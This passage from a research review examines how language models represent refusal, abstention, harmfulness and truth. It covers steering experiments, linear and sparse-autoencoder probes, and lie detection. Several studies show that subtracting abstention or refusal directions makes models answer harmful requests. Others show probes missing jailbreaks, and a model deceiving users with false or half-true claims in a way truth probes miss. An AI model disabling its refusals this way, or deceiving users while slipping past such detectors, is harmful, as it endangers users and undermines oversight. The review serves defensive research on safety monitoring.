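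The harmless prompts are another reason for caution, because they all came from one dataset, Alpaca, which makes the seven directions similar to one another whatever the model represents. Suppose the average activations for violence, privacy violations and harmless prompts are all equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. The directions from the harmless corner to the other two are then 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5, even though violence is no closer to privacy violations than to harmless text. The same effect may explain part of the overlap between the eleven refusal directions of Joad and colleagues, who compared each kind of refusal with ordinary requests.

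Maruyama and Pace also steered the instruct model, which refused about 31 percent of a balanced mixture of harmful and harmless prompts without steering. Steering toward harmfulness raised the refusal rate a great deal, sometimes to nearly 100 percent, while steering away from it lowered the rate only modestly. They suggest that harmfulness is just one of the inputs to refusal, so reducing it isn't enough to switch refusal off. However, the rate could rise by about 69 points but fall by only about 31, which would make the effects look unequal even if that explanation were wrong.

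These steering tests measure harmfulness by counting refusals, but the work of Zhao and colleagues casts doubt on using one to measure the other. Maruyama and Pace acknowledge this problem and say they used refusal because it is the standard measure in such experiments. Asking the steered model whether each request could cause harm would be a more direct test.

*Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) uses a separate probe for each of many kinds of harm and studies the subspace that the probes span. Steering the model along the main direction of that subspace nearly eliminated harmfulness, with little loss of usefulness. A single direction may therefore be enough to change a model's behaviour across many kinds of harm, even if detecting each kind requires a separate probe.

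### Declining for lack of knowledge

A model may decline to answer because it does not know the answer. Researchers can study this kind of refusal with ordinary factual questions, so they might use it as a proxy for safety refusal. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son and colleagues compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four prompts.

The prompts in a set share a topic and a format. One template is about how to find the phone number for a target. In the knowledge prompt, the target is something the model can't know about, such as a person who doesn't exist. In the safety prompt, the target is real but sensitive. Each of these prompts has a control with a target the model can easily answer about.

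Son and colleagues used six models. Three were instruct models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The other three were versions of these that they fine-tuned first on knowledge refusals and then on safety refusals.

The direction for each kind of refusal was the mean difference between the refused prompts and their controls. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across the six models.

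Similarities this high are unlikely to be chance, but the directions may share something other than refusal. In both cases, the control replaces the refused prompt's problematic target with an ordinary one, so part of the similarity could reflect how unusual the target is. Son and colleagues checked whether the shared templates explained the similarity. The activations for the two refused prompts were less alike than those for the two controls, which use the same templates. This makes the templates an unlikely explanation for similar activations, but it doesn't show what the two directions have in common. Pairs of prompts that the model answers, one with an unusual target and one with an ordinary target, could show how much of the similarity is unrelated to refusal.

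### What the common component adds

Son and colleagues also split each direction into a common part and a remainder. They scaled both directions to length 1 and took the bisector, the direction halfway between them. Each direction had a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on the bisector and a remainder of length 0.32 to 0.39. They conclude that the dominant part of each direction is shared.

These numbers follow from the cosine similarity alone. Call the two unit vectors a and b and their cosine similarity c. The bisector is a + b divided by its length, which is √(2 + 2c). Multiplying a by a + b gives 1 + c, so the projection of a on the bisector is

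(1 + c) / √(2 + 2c) = √((1 + c) / 2).

By Pythagoras, the remainder has length √((1 − c) / 2). The results for b are the same.

| Cosine similarity | Projection on the bisector | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The first two rows reproduce the reported ranges, so the large common component gives the same information as the cosine similarity. It is not additional evidence that the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism. Even perpendicular directions, which have nothing in common, each have a projection of 0.71 on their bisector.

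A separate test with probes adds evidence because the cosine similarity doesn't determine its result. A probe for refusal in general scored about 0.45 higher in AUROC than the same probe trained on shuffled labels, while a probe for the type-specific part scored about 0.11 higher than its shuffled version.

### Why similar directions can transfer unequally

Son and colleagues then trained probes on one kind of refusal to tell refused prompts from controls, and tested them on the other kind. The table gives the range of accuracy across the six models, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

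| Probe trained on | Tested on knowledge prompts | Tested on safety prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusal | 0.95–0.96 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Safety refusal | 0.80–0.86 | 0.82–0.86 |

The safety probes worked about as well on knowledge prompts as on safety prompts. The knowledge probes were the most accurate on their own material but did little better than guessing on safety prompts. The same imbalance appeared in two newer models, with the order of fine-tuning reversed, and with another set of matched prompts. A refusal detector developed on factual questions would therefore have worked poorly on harmful requests.

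A cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't account for a difference between them. To see how the two results fit together, suppose an activation has two numbers, and controls average (0, 0) for both kinds of refusal. Refused safety prompts average (2, 0) and refused knowledge prompts average (2, 1.5). The two mean differences then have a cosine similarity of 4 / (2 × 2.5) = 0.8.

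Suppose the numbers are independent and normally distributed around these averages. The first number has a standard deviation of 1 in every group. The second has a standard deviation of 0.5 among knowledge prompts and 1 among safety prompts.

The best safety probe uses only the first number, with a cutoff of 1, because the second doesn't differ between refused safety prompts and their controls. It correctly classifies 84 percent of safety prompts and also 84 percent of knowledge prompts, since the first number follows the same pattern in both.

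The best knowledge probe weights each number by its difference divided by its variance. This gives 2/1 = 2 for the first number and 1.5/0.25 = 6 for the second, which scale down to weights of 1 and 3. Refused knowledge prompts then score 2 + 3 × 1.5 = 6.5 on average and controls score 0, so the cutoff is 3.25. The probe classifies 96 percent of knowledge prompts correctly. On safety prompts, the second number doesn't help separate refused prompts from controls, yet it still gets most of the weight. Refused safety prompts average only 2, below the cutoff, so the probe misses most of them and its overall accuracy on safety prompts is 60 percent.

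The example gives 96, 84, 84 and 60 percent, close to the real results. Everything that marks a safety refusal in the example also marks a knowledge refusal, but knowledge prompts also contain a more reliable clue. The knowledge probe uses that clue instead of the shared one, which would have transferred to safety refusals.

Son and colleagues compared mean differences but tested probes, and the two can point in quite different directions. Kazei found an angle of 63 degrees between a probe and a mean difference for the same refusals in Qwen3-1.7B. In the example, using the knowledge mean difference as the classifier raises accuracy on safety prompts from 60 to 77 percent. The poor transfer therefore partly reflects how probes work, and may be weaker evidence of how the model refuses.

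Son and colleagues interpret the imbalance instead as a sign that safety refusal depends more on a shared mechanism. In their account, the decision to refuse forms first and the reason for it later. They measured how far each kind of refusal moved the activations along a direction specific to knowledge refusal. Both shifts stayed near zero through most of the network and separated in the final layers. In those layers, the common direction favoured words like "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two refusal directions favoured words like "presently" for knowledge refusals, and "illegal" and "privacy" for safety refusals.

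The vocabulary is reasonable evidence that the model puts its reasons for refusing into words in late layers, but the timing is less certain because differences between activations tend to grow with depth. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the change in activations that accompanies refusal had a length of 2.2 at layer 4 and 81.7 at layer 18. Son and colleagues didn't correct for this growth, so some of the separation in late layers may reflect size alone. The unequal transfer was already present in early layers, so the activations distinguish the two kinds of refusal well before the model words a reply.

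### Other prompts give other similarities

Three more studies from 2026 compare abstention, meaning declining for lack of knowledge, with refusing on safety grounds. *Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses two smaller models, mainly Qwen3-4B. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests for a single abstention direction shared by questions with missing evidence, unsolvable maths problems and questions with false premises.

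| Study | Models | Cosine similarity of knowledge and safety directions |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 (7–9 billion parameters) | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Lim and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 (8–12 billion) | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0.19 |
| Aaliyan | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 on average, 0.18 at most |

Differences between models can't explain this range. Both studies tested the instruct version of Gemma 2 9B, where Son and colleagues got 0.71 and Aaliyan got 0.12. The choice of layer may contribute, since Son and colleagues report the highest similarity across layers. But in Aaliyan's Llama model, the similarity didn't exceed 0.18 at any layer.

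The prompts are a more likely explanation. Son and colleagues used the same templates for both kinds of refusal. Itai and colleagues matched each refused prompt with a control, but they took the direction for knowledge refusals from factual questions and the direction for safety refusals from instructions in a collection of harmful requests.

The studies also differ in whether the models declined. Son and colleagues required every model to refuse. Lim and colleagues computed their directions from answerable and unanswerable questions, whether or not the model declined to answer them. If a model tries to answer many of the unanswerable questions, the mean difference partly represents the kind of question rather than the act of declining. Du and colleagues had the same problem with base models that seldom refused harmful requests.

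Matched prompts also produce directions that steer better. Itai and colleagues found that directions from separate datasets, the usual source of refusal directions, had consistently smaller effects on whether the model declined than directions from their matched pairs. A similarity of 0.05 or 0.79 between knowledge and safety refusal therefore reflects the particular prompts as well as the two concepts.

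### Changing one kind of refusal through the other

Interventions give a better idea of whether refusal and abstention are separate. Aaliyan removed the safety direction from Llama-3.1-8B, which cut refusal of harmful requests from 98 to 16 percent. Abstention went from 82 to 88 percent, a change small enough to be chance. In this experiment, abstention didn't depend on the safety direction.

The reverse test was less informative because removing the abstention direction only weakly affected abstention itself, even though a probe on the material used for that direction reached perfect accuracy. Removing it was therefore unlikely to change safety refusal. The experiment shows that abstention can persist after the refusal direction is removed, but not that refusal is also independent of abstention.

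Itai and colleagues studied how Qwen3-4B responds to three kinds of prompt: ambiguous questions, questions about unknown facts, and harmful requests. Steering with the direction for knowledge or for harm changed how often the model declined each kind. Subtracting the direction for ambiguity reduced abstention on questions about unknown facts but barely affected refusals of harmful requests.

One example involved a made-up film character, Susie Trenton. Without steering, the model answered that it didn't recall anyone of that name. After the researchers subtracted the harm direction, it called her a main character and invented an actress who had played her. An intervention meant to make a model less cautious about harm can therefore also make it fabricate facts.

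Lim and colleagues found a more serious effect that ran the other way. Their abstention and refusal directions looked clearly different when judged by style of reply. When asked about Cleopatra, Llama denied that any record of such a person existed if the abstention direction was added, and said it couldn't provide information on the subject if the refusal direction was added. Across the three models, 87 to 96 percent of valid replies under the abstention direction cited a lack of knowledge or a faulty question, while at least 96 percent of those under the refusal direction cited safety.

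Lim and colleagues then subtracted the abstention direction while the models read 100 harmful requests. The models refused almost all of the requests without steering, but answered 72 to 100 percent of them with the direction subtracted. The share of replies that a safety classifier judged harmful rose from at most 3 percent to 84 percent in Llama, 36 percent in Qwen and 94 percent in Gemma. In Llama and Gemma, subtracting the abstention direction prevented refusal more often than subtracting the refusal direction did, even though the researchers had computed the abstention direction without any harmful prompts.

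The overlap between the abstention and refusal directions only partly explains why steering with the abstention direction changes how many harmful requests a model answers. Lim and colleagues removed the part of the abstention direction that lay along the refusal direction and steered with the rest. The effect became much weaker in Qwen and Gemma, but in Llama the share of harmful requests answered only fell from 88 to 87 percent. Later layers may link the two directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found for perpendicular refusal directions.

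The size of the push alone seems unlikely to explain the rise in harmful replies. The push was 65 percent of the typical activation size in Llama and Qwen, enough to disturb a model in many ways, but only 5 percent in Gemma, where harmful replies rose most. A push of the same size in a random direction left refusal almost unchanged in all three models. Lim and colleagues tested only one random direction per model, so this control is weaker than it could be.

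The abstention direction may also represent holding back in general, not just uncertainty about facts. Adding it made models hold back even in open-ended conversation, where there is no fact to be unsure about. If the direction is this general, subtracting it would make a model more willing to answer anything, including harmful requests. Lim and colleagues leave this possibility open.

Training gives a more reassuring result than steering. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) uses a single example to teach Qwen3-4B when to abstain. The weight update from this example was almost perpendicular to the update from safety-refusal training, with a cosine similarity of −0.03. Two unrelated updates would give a similar figure, so the model's behaviour is stronger evidence. After the training, it refused 98.4 percent of harmful test requests, up from 93.8 percent, and none of the harmless ones. However, this result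 comes from training a model to abstain, and it may not hold for a developer who wants a model to say "I don't know" less often. Lim and colleagues pushed models in that direction, and the models began to answer harmful requests.

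## Harmful-request detectors that fail on new data

Researchers can study a target concept directly instead of inferring it from a proxy, for example by training a probe on harmful requests to detect harm. The probe may still learn a proxy for harm, however, because requests labelled "harmful" in a dataset usually have other features in common. These may include similar sentence structures, formatting and alarming words.

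### High accuracy on familiar data only

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell malicious requests from harmless ones in instruct models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Each probe used the last token's activation in the last layer. Accuracy was above 98 percent when the test requests came from the same datasets as the training requests.

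Wang and colleagues trained probes on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful requests from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested them on three other datasets. They report that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 points, but the drop was much larger on harmful requests than on harmless instructions. Accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on Dolly, which contains harmless instructions, and by 56 to 99 points on HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain harmful requests. Most of the probes' errors were therefore harmful requests misclassified as harmless.

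The cutoff could be part of the problem. If all scores are lower on new data, a probe can miss every harmful request even though it still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. Lower scores can't explain the worst case, in which a probe for Gemma-3-27B flagged harmless requests more often than harmful ones. It flagged 10 percent of the harmless Dolly instructions, but only 1 percent of the harmful AdvBench requests and none of the harmful HarmBench requests.

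### What the probes had learned

Wang and colleagues first compared the probes with naive Bayes classifiers that used only counts of words and short word sequences. On familiar data, the classifiers were 84 to 100 percent accurate, mostly above 95. Words alone are therefore nearly enough to separate the datasets, although this doesn't prove that the probes relied on words.

The next experiment tested the probes more directly by having GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify the new version as harmless. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to change their structure too. The table gives results for probes trained on Alpaca and AdvBench.

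| Model | Accuracy on original data | Harmless versions flagged | Paraphrased harmless versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The probes flagged most of the harmless versions and far fewer of the paraphrases. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instruction patterns, meaning the typical phrasing of requests in these datasets.

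The first result is strong evidence that the probes relied on something other than harm, though some of the harmless versions were odd. GPT-4o was told to use similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", and a probe might treat such a phrase as a misspelled description of a crime. The second result needs another control, which is to test the probes on paraphrased harmful requests. If the probes still flagged those requests, they had learned something about harm as well as phrasing; otherwise, they had learned little except phrasing.

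The probes also responded to trigger words. On the safe prompts in XSTest, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, they raised false alarms 40 to 80 percent of the time.

Changing the classifier or the layer didn't stop the probes from failing on new data. After the first layer, where a model has done little processing, probes reached 94 to 98 percent accuracy on familiar data but detected only 23 to 33 percent of AdvBench requests. Base models gave similar results to instruct models, so post-training wasn't the cause.

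When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5 percent of the time. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. This may be true, but word counts also separate harmful from safe requests well in two of the four datasets in this test, so the harmless rewrites would have been a harder test.

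### What probes add to the words

A fairer test of a probe uses prompts in which harmful and harmless requests contain the same alarming words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, which pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?", and tested them on types of prompt that were missing from the training data. In four base models, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text-only classifier's. The probes therefore use information that simple text features don't capture.

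The advantage varied more on prompts from other sources, from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of prompts that sounded harmful but were harmless. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful.

Tsatsos also applied the base models' probes, unchanged, to instruct and reasoning models trained from the same base models. The AUROC never fell by more than 0.015. In this respect, harmfulness is more like the truth of simple statements than like refusal, whose direction changes in post-training. But a probe that detects alarming wording might transfer just as well, because all the models receive the same prompts.

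### Harmful intent as a test of sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help to detect harmful intent. The team had no list of a model's true features to check SAEs against, so it looked for a practical task on which good SAEs should plausibly do better than simpler methods. The task also had to be objectively measurable and matter to other people.

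An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation, including numbers that reflect formatting, so it can learn accidental differences between datasets. Smith and colleagues expected a probe limited to a few SAE features, such as ones for danger or violence, to have less opportunity to learn these differences and therefore to be better at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts.

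The probes' training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, harmless ones from Alpaca, and difficult cases. Some harmful requests included jailbreak text and still counted as harmful if the model answered them, which kept harmfulness separate from refusal. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but only asked how many words it contained. The out-of-distribution test used different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless tasks.

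In the instruct version of Gemma 2 9B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on new data. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes that used about 20 SAE features did well on familiar data but were clearly worse than the linear probe on new data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

The SAE also lost relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, performance fell by 0.002 on familiar data and 0.048 on new data. A test on familiar data alone would have suggested that the SAE kept nearly everything the probe needed.

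Differences in training data may explain why the linear probe succeeded despite the failures in *False Sense of Security*, which also used AdvBench as new data. Smith and colleagues had trained on difficult cases and removed some accidental differences between the datasets, which SAEs helped them find. For example, the harmful examples were all instructions while Alpaca included questions, so one of the SAE features that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca responded to question marks. Fixing the formatting also helped the linear probe, so comparing its results with those of the SAEs somewhat understates how useful the SAEs were.

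The form of the requests could also explain some of the failures that Wang and colleagues found. A probe trained to detect harm on ForbiddenQuestions, a dataset of questions, may classify questions as harmful and instructions as harmless. It would then miss the instructions in HarmBench.

### How much one task should count

After these results, the Google DeepMind team made basic SAE research a lower priority but kept using SAEs for exploratory work. It turned to subjects such as how models differ from one another and how deception works in models built to show it. Smith and colleagues say the harmful-intent result alone wouldn't have changed their plans. They also considered other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, along with known flaws in SAEs.

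In an online exchange with a member of the team, Sam Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, rather than the main claims about SAEs. Even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into understandable features, he argued, a probe that used only a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. He therefore saw the experiment's failure as evidence against interpretability in general.

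The team member answered that the team disagreed about how much weight this one task deserved, but argued that if usefulness is the reason for studying SAEs, then SAEs should work on tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. The team member would have accepted slightly worse performance, but the size of the gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

Marks added that he would consider it a fair test if people used their understanding of the features to choose which ones the probe could use. His objection applies to the probes with few features, but less to the probe on the SAE's reconstructions. That probe could use all the information the SAE had kept and still lost accuracy on new data, so the loss was due to the SAE.

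Another commenter suggested that a model's own concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the benchmark's. An SAE feature for the model's concept would then score worse against the benchmark's labels, even if it described the model more accurately. Smith and colleagues also considered that harmful intent may be a vague concept that depends on the labellers' values, but they note that the linear probe's success would be surprising if so.

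### Sparse probes on 113 datasets

Results for easier concepts mostly agree with the result for harmful intent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary methods on 113 datasets, covering subjects such as headlines, grammar and athletes' sports. It focused on four difficult conditions: few examples, unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data.

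Where possible, the researchers imitated the choice a practitioner would face. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from ordinary methods only and then with SAE probes added. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should improve test results. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 datasets, but average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes brought no overall improvement with scarce or unbalanced data either. With wrong labels or shifted data, the average SAE probe did worse than logistic regression.

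An SAE feature can be narrower than the concept it seems to represent. For example, a feature for "living room" identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. It didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried a test close to the one Marks proposed. They had a language model rank eight features by their relevance to the task, and dropped the less relevant ones. On two of the shifted datasets, this raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. Irrelevant features therefore accounted for only a small part of the drop.

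They also found that a weak baseline can make SAEs look better than they are. SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2 percent of datasets when both read only the last token. That rose to 19.6 percent when only the SAE probes could combine information from the whole prompt, and fell to 8.7 percent when both could.

Which kind of probe works better on new data depends on the model. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested SAE probes and ordinary probes on malicious prompts from datasets the probes weren't trained on. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.838 for the SAE probe. In Gemma-3-27B, the SAE probe was better, with an accuracy of 76.2 percent compared with 68.3 percent.

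### More varied training data

Fomin used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless text, and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Fomin trained a probe on 17 of the datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset.

The table compares the results with those of Wang and colleagues for the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

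| Training data | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged | HarmBench requests caught | AdvBench requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions (Wang and colleagues) | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval (Wang and colleagues) | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| All datasets except the test dataset (Fomin) | 0.4% | 42.8% | 90.8% |

The probe with the most varied training data detected more harmful requests and raised fewer false alarms. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different classifiers and some of Fomin's other datasets may resemble AdvBench, but the improvement is large. The probe still missed more than half of the HarmBench requests.

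Ordinary tests, which draw training and test prompts from the same datasets, don't reveal this weakness. The probe had an AUROC of 0.996 on such tests, compared with 0.912 on datasets left out of training. The gap was between 8 and 16.5 points in the four main models. The weakness also affects comparisons between models. The detection rate on the same dataset of injected instructions was 98.9 percent in Llama and 0 percent in a small Qwen model.

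Using more datasets doesn't automatically remove accidental clues. Eleven of the 17 datasets in the main test were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so for those, identifying the source is enough to predict the label. A classifier using SAE features identified the source dataset 96.6 percent of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including giving some examples more weight and removing the directions that identify a dataset, but none came close to closing the gap. Removing those directions made the probe slightly worse, while removing random ones had almost no effect. The signals for source and harm therefore seem to overlap, which makes it hard to remove one and keep the other.

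Developers can also choose training examples that resemble the errors they want to prevent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included "hard negatives" (harmless security questions that look like attacks) and both harmless and malicious multi-turn conversations. The probe selected for further tests flagged 6.7 percent of new hard negatives and 0.7 percent of ordinary harmless prompts.

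Varied training examples weren't enough for very long prompts. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99 percent of attacks because averaging diluted the signal from the harmful passage. A more flexible probe that learned how much weight to give each token missed 88 percent. The selected probe, which uses the highest-scoring short window of tokens, missed 3 percent without any training on long prompts. Training the flexible probe on long prompts also worked, but at 22 times the cost. The failure therefore came from both the probe's training data and how it combined scores.

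The selected probe still missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns, even though it was trained on conversations of that kind. Every detector in the study also missed some jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues reduced the overall error by using the probe for clear cases and a language model for the rest, about 8 percent of prompts. Their estimates have wide margins of error, but the work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

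### Asking the model to classify the request

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tried to make the model's activations easier to read by adding a short instruction after the user's request, telling the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. A probe read the activation at the end of this instruction, and the system then discarded the instruction so that it didn't affect the reply. They trained and tested probes on 13 datasets, again leaving out one at a time.

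The instruction raised the average AUROC on new data by 3.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 points in Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.6 points in Qwen3.5-9B, whose AUROC was already high. Gains were larger on some difficult datasets, such as HarmBench, where Llama's AUROC rose from 81 to 91 points.

Most of the gain remained when the prompt didn't mention malice. When David and Fomin told the model to classify the input as "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, the average gain was 3.6 points in Llama and 2.7 in Gemma. Telling the model only to read the message carefully had little effect. Naming the real categories helped mainly when the cutoff allowed very few false alarms.

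The remedy therefore improves the detection of harmful requests without showing that the probe detects harm itself. David and Fomin do not claim that it does, and they cite Wang and colleagues' findings as a reason for caution. The remedy may be enough for a developer who only needs a better detector, but not for a researcher who wants to know how a model represents harmfulness.

### Matched pairs

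Matched pairs are a more direct way to keep probes from relying on wording. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) report that the words alone predict the label in many public safety datasets, and that probes come close to their best performance with only 32 labelled examples. They built six new datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the part that decides the label. In one pair about printing banknotes, the harmful request mentions "twenty pound notes" and the harmless one "stage money". They also tracked words that kept appearing under one label and used them under the other in later pairs, so that no single word would predict the label.

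They studied truth first, and then tested whether the same formulas described harm, jailbreaks and three other tasks. They define a probe's error as 1 minus its AUROC. If N is the size of the model in billions of parameters and D is the number of labelled examples, the lowest error the probe can reach is

E(N) = A × N^(−α),

and its error with D examples is

E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N).

For truth in the Qwen2.5 models, A is 0.15, α is 0.22 and B is 3,400. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the formulas give an error of about 0.14 with 10,000 examples and 0.10 with a million. More examples would hardly reduce the error further, but a 72-billion-parameter model could reach about 0.06.

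The formula for model size also fitted the other five tasks, though less closely for judging whether content breaks a policy. Its parameters, A and α, had to be estimated separately for each task. The general pattern therefore held for both truth and harm, but a developer couldn't use results on true and false statements to calculate how many harmful requests a probe would miss.

Probes trained on matched pairs still need to be tested on data from new sources. Wu and Wei held out pairs for testing, but built them by the same process as the training pairs, using Claude to write the harmful and harmless requests. A probe could therefore learn patterns in how Claude makes a request harmless, and only tests on requests from another source would reveal this.

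## From true and false statements to lies

Wu and Wei studied truth and harm side by side. An older line of research uses truth to study a safety concept, proposing a probe that separates true statements from false ones as a way to detect dishonesty. A liar normally says something false, so truth looks like an unusually good proxy for honesty. But a false statement need not be a lie, and a model can mislead someone using only true statements.

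### One claim, several explanations

In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that falsely tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The model may do so because it lacks accurate information, because it learned in training to agree with users, or because the false claim serves a goal it has. The table adapts their example.

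| Situation | Is the claim false? | Does the model represent it as false? | Does the model make it in order to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has learned wrong information about the supplement | Yes | No | No |
| A user asks for an example of a dishonest advertisement | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model has a goal of selling the supplement and knows that the trials failed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
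| The model says that people in a trial felt calmer, but not that a placebo worked just as well | No | No | Yes |

At best, a truth probe detects whether the model represents the claim as false. Such a probe would flag the dishonest sales pitch, but it would also flag the advertisement the user asked for and miss the half-truth about the trial.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as lying or deception. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. Shi and colleagues define deception as output that systematically gives people false beliefs, whatever process produced it. The requested advertisement could therefore count as a lie under the first definition, and the honest mistake could count as deception under the second.

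### Truth probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, wrote 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, mostly by filling in templates from tables of facts. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and replacing the 1 with a number from another row of the table makes it false. They trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations on five topics, then tested it on the sixth. The network's average accuracy was 71 percent with one model's activations and 83 percent with another's. The first model was about 54 percent accurate when given a few labelled examples and asked directly.

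Despite the paper's title, this dataset contains no lies. Its false statements mostly came from mixing up rows of a table. Azaria and Mitchell's explanation of why models produce falsehoods is also about mistakes rather than lying. For example, once a model has written "Pluto is the smallest", it has few ways to finish the sentence correctly.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA and tested them on negated statements. Accuracy was 81 to 83 percent on scientific statements but 37 to 41 percent on their negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe unaffected by the word "not" would have scored about 18 percent on the negations, so these probes performed between that level and chance. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training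 data raised accuracy on the negations to only 53 to 60 percent.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned another feature that correlated with truth in the training data. The failure is especially serious for a lie detector, which is supposed to read what a model believes, because anyone who believes a statement should reject its negation. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) applies the same standard, arguing that a probe with incoherent verdicts has not revealed what the model judges to be true.

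Marks and Tegmark responded by using only simple, unambiguous statements and by training some probes on statements together with their opposites. In the two larger models they tested, probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their opposites were more than 95 percent accurate at judging whether statements about the meanings of Spanish words were true. The two sets of statements share neither topic nor sentence structure, so this is good evidence that the probes had found something general.

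They also traced how a 13-billion-parameter model handles negation. In the early layers, true and false statements about cities differed in one direction, and their negated versions differed in the opposite direction. The two directions became perpendicular and then aligned in later layers. *Truth is Universal*, which gave the two-dimensional account of truth and negation, reported 94 percent accuracy on simple statements and 95 percent on more complex lies.

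By 2024, researchers had largely solved the negation problem for simple statements. Marks and Tegmark acknowledged a remaining problem, that researchers can't use uncontroversial statements to distinguish what is true from what is commonly believed.

### Transfer within a type of task

That distinction matters for TruthfulQA, which includes many questions that can lead a model to repeat a popular misconception. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed the mean difference between correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions each from ARC (science questions), the biology questions in MMLU (a broad knowledge test) and TruthfulQA.

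In two of the three small models they compared, the three directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities below 0.15. The transfer results are more informative than these angles. The direction from ARC also helped pick the right answers on related MMLU subjects, where it beat the model's own ranking of the answers by 6 to 20 percentage points, but it didn't help on TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues cite Orgad and colleagues, who had earlier found the same pattern with trained probes, which transferred between similar tasks but not between different ones.

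Using a direction computed from TruthfulQA itself to choose answers gave the correct one 72 to 81 percent of the time, compared with only 29 to 40 percent for choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. Armstrong and colleagues first took this as a sign that the model's activations contain more information about correctness than the model uses in its output. By October 2026, they had retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

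Several other studies from late 2026 support the more sceptical answer:

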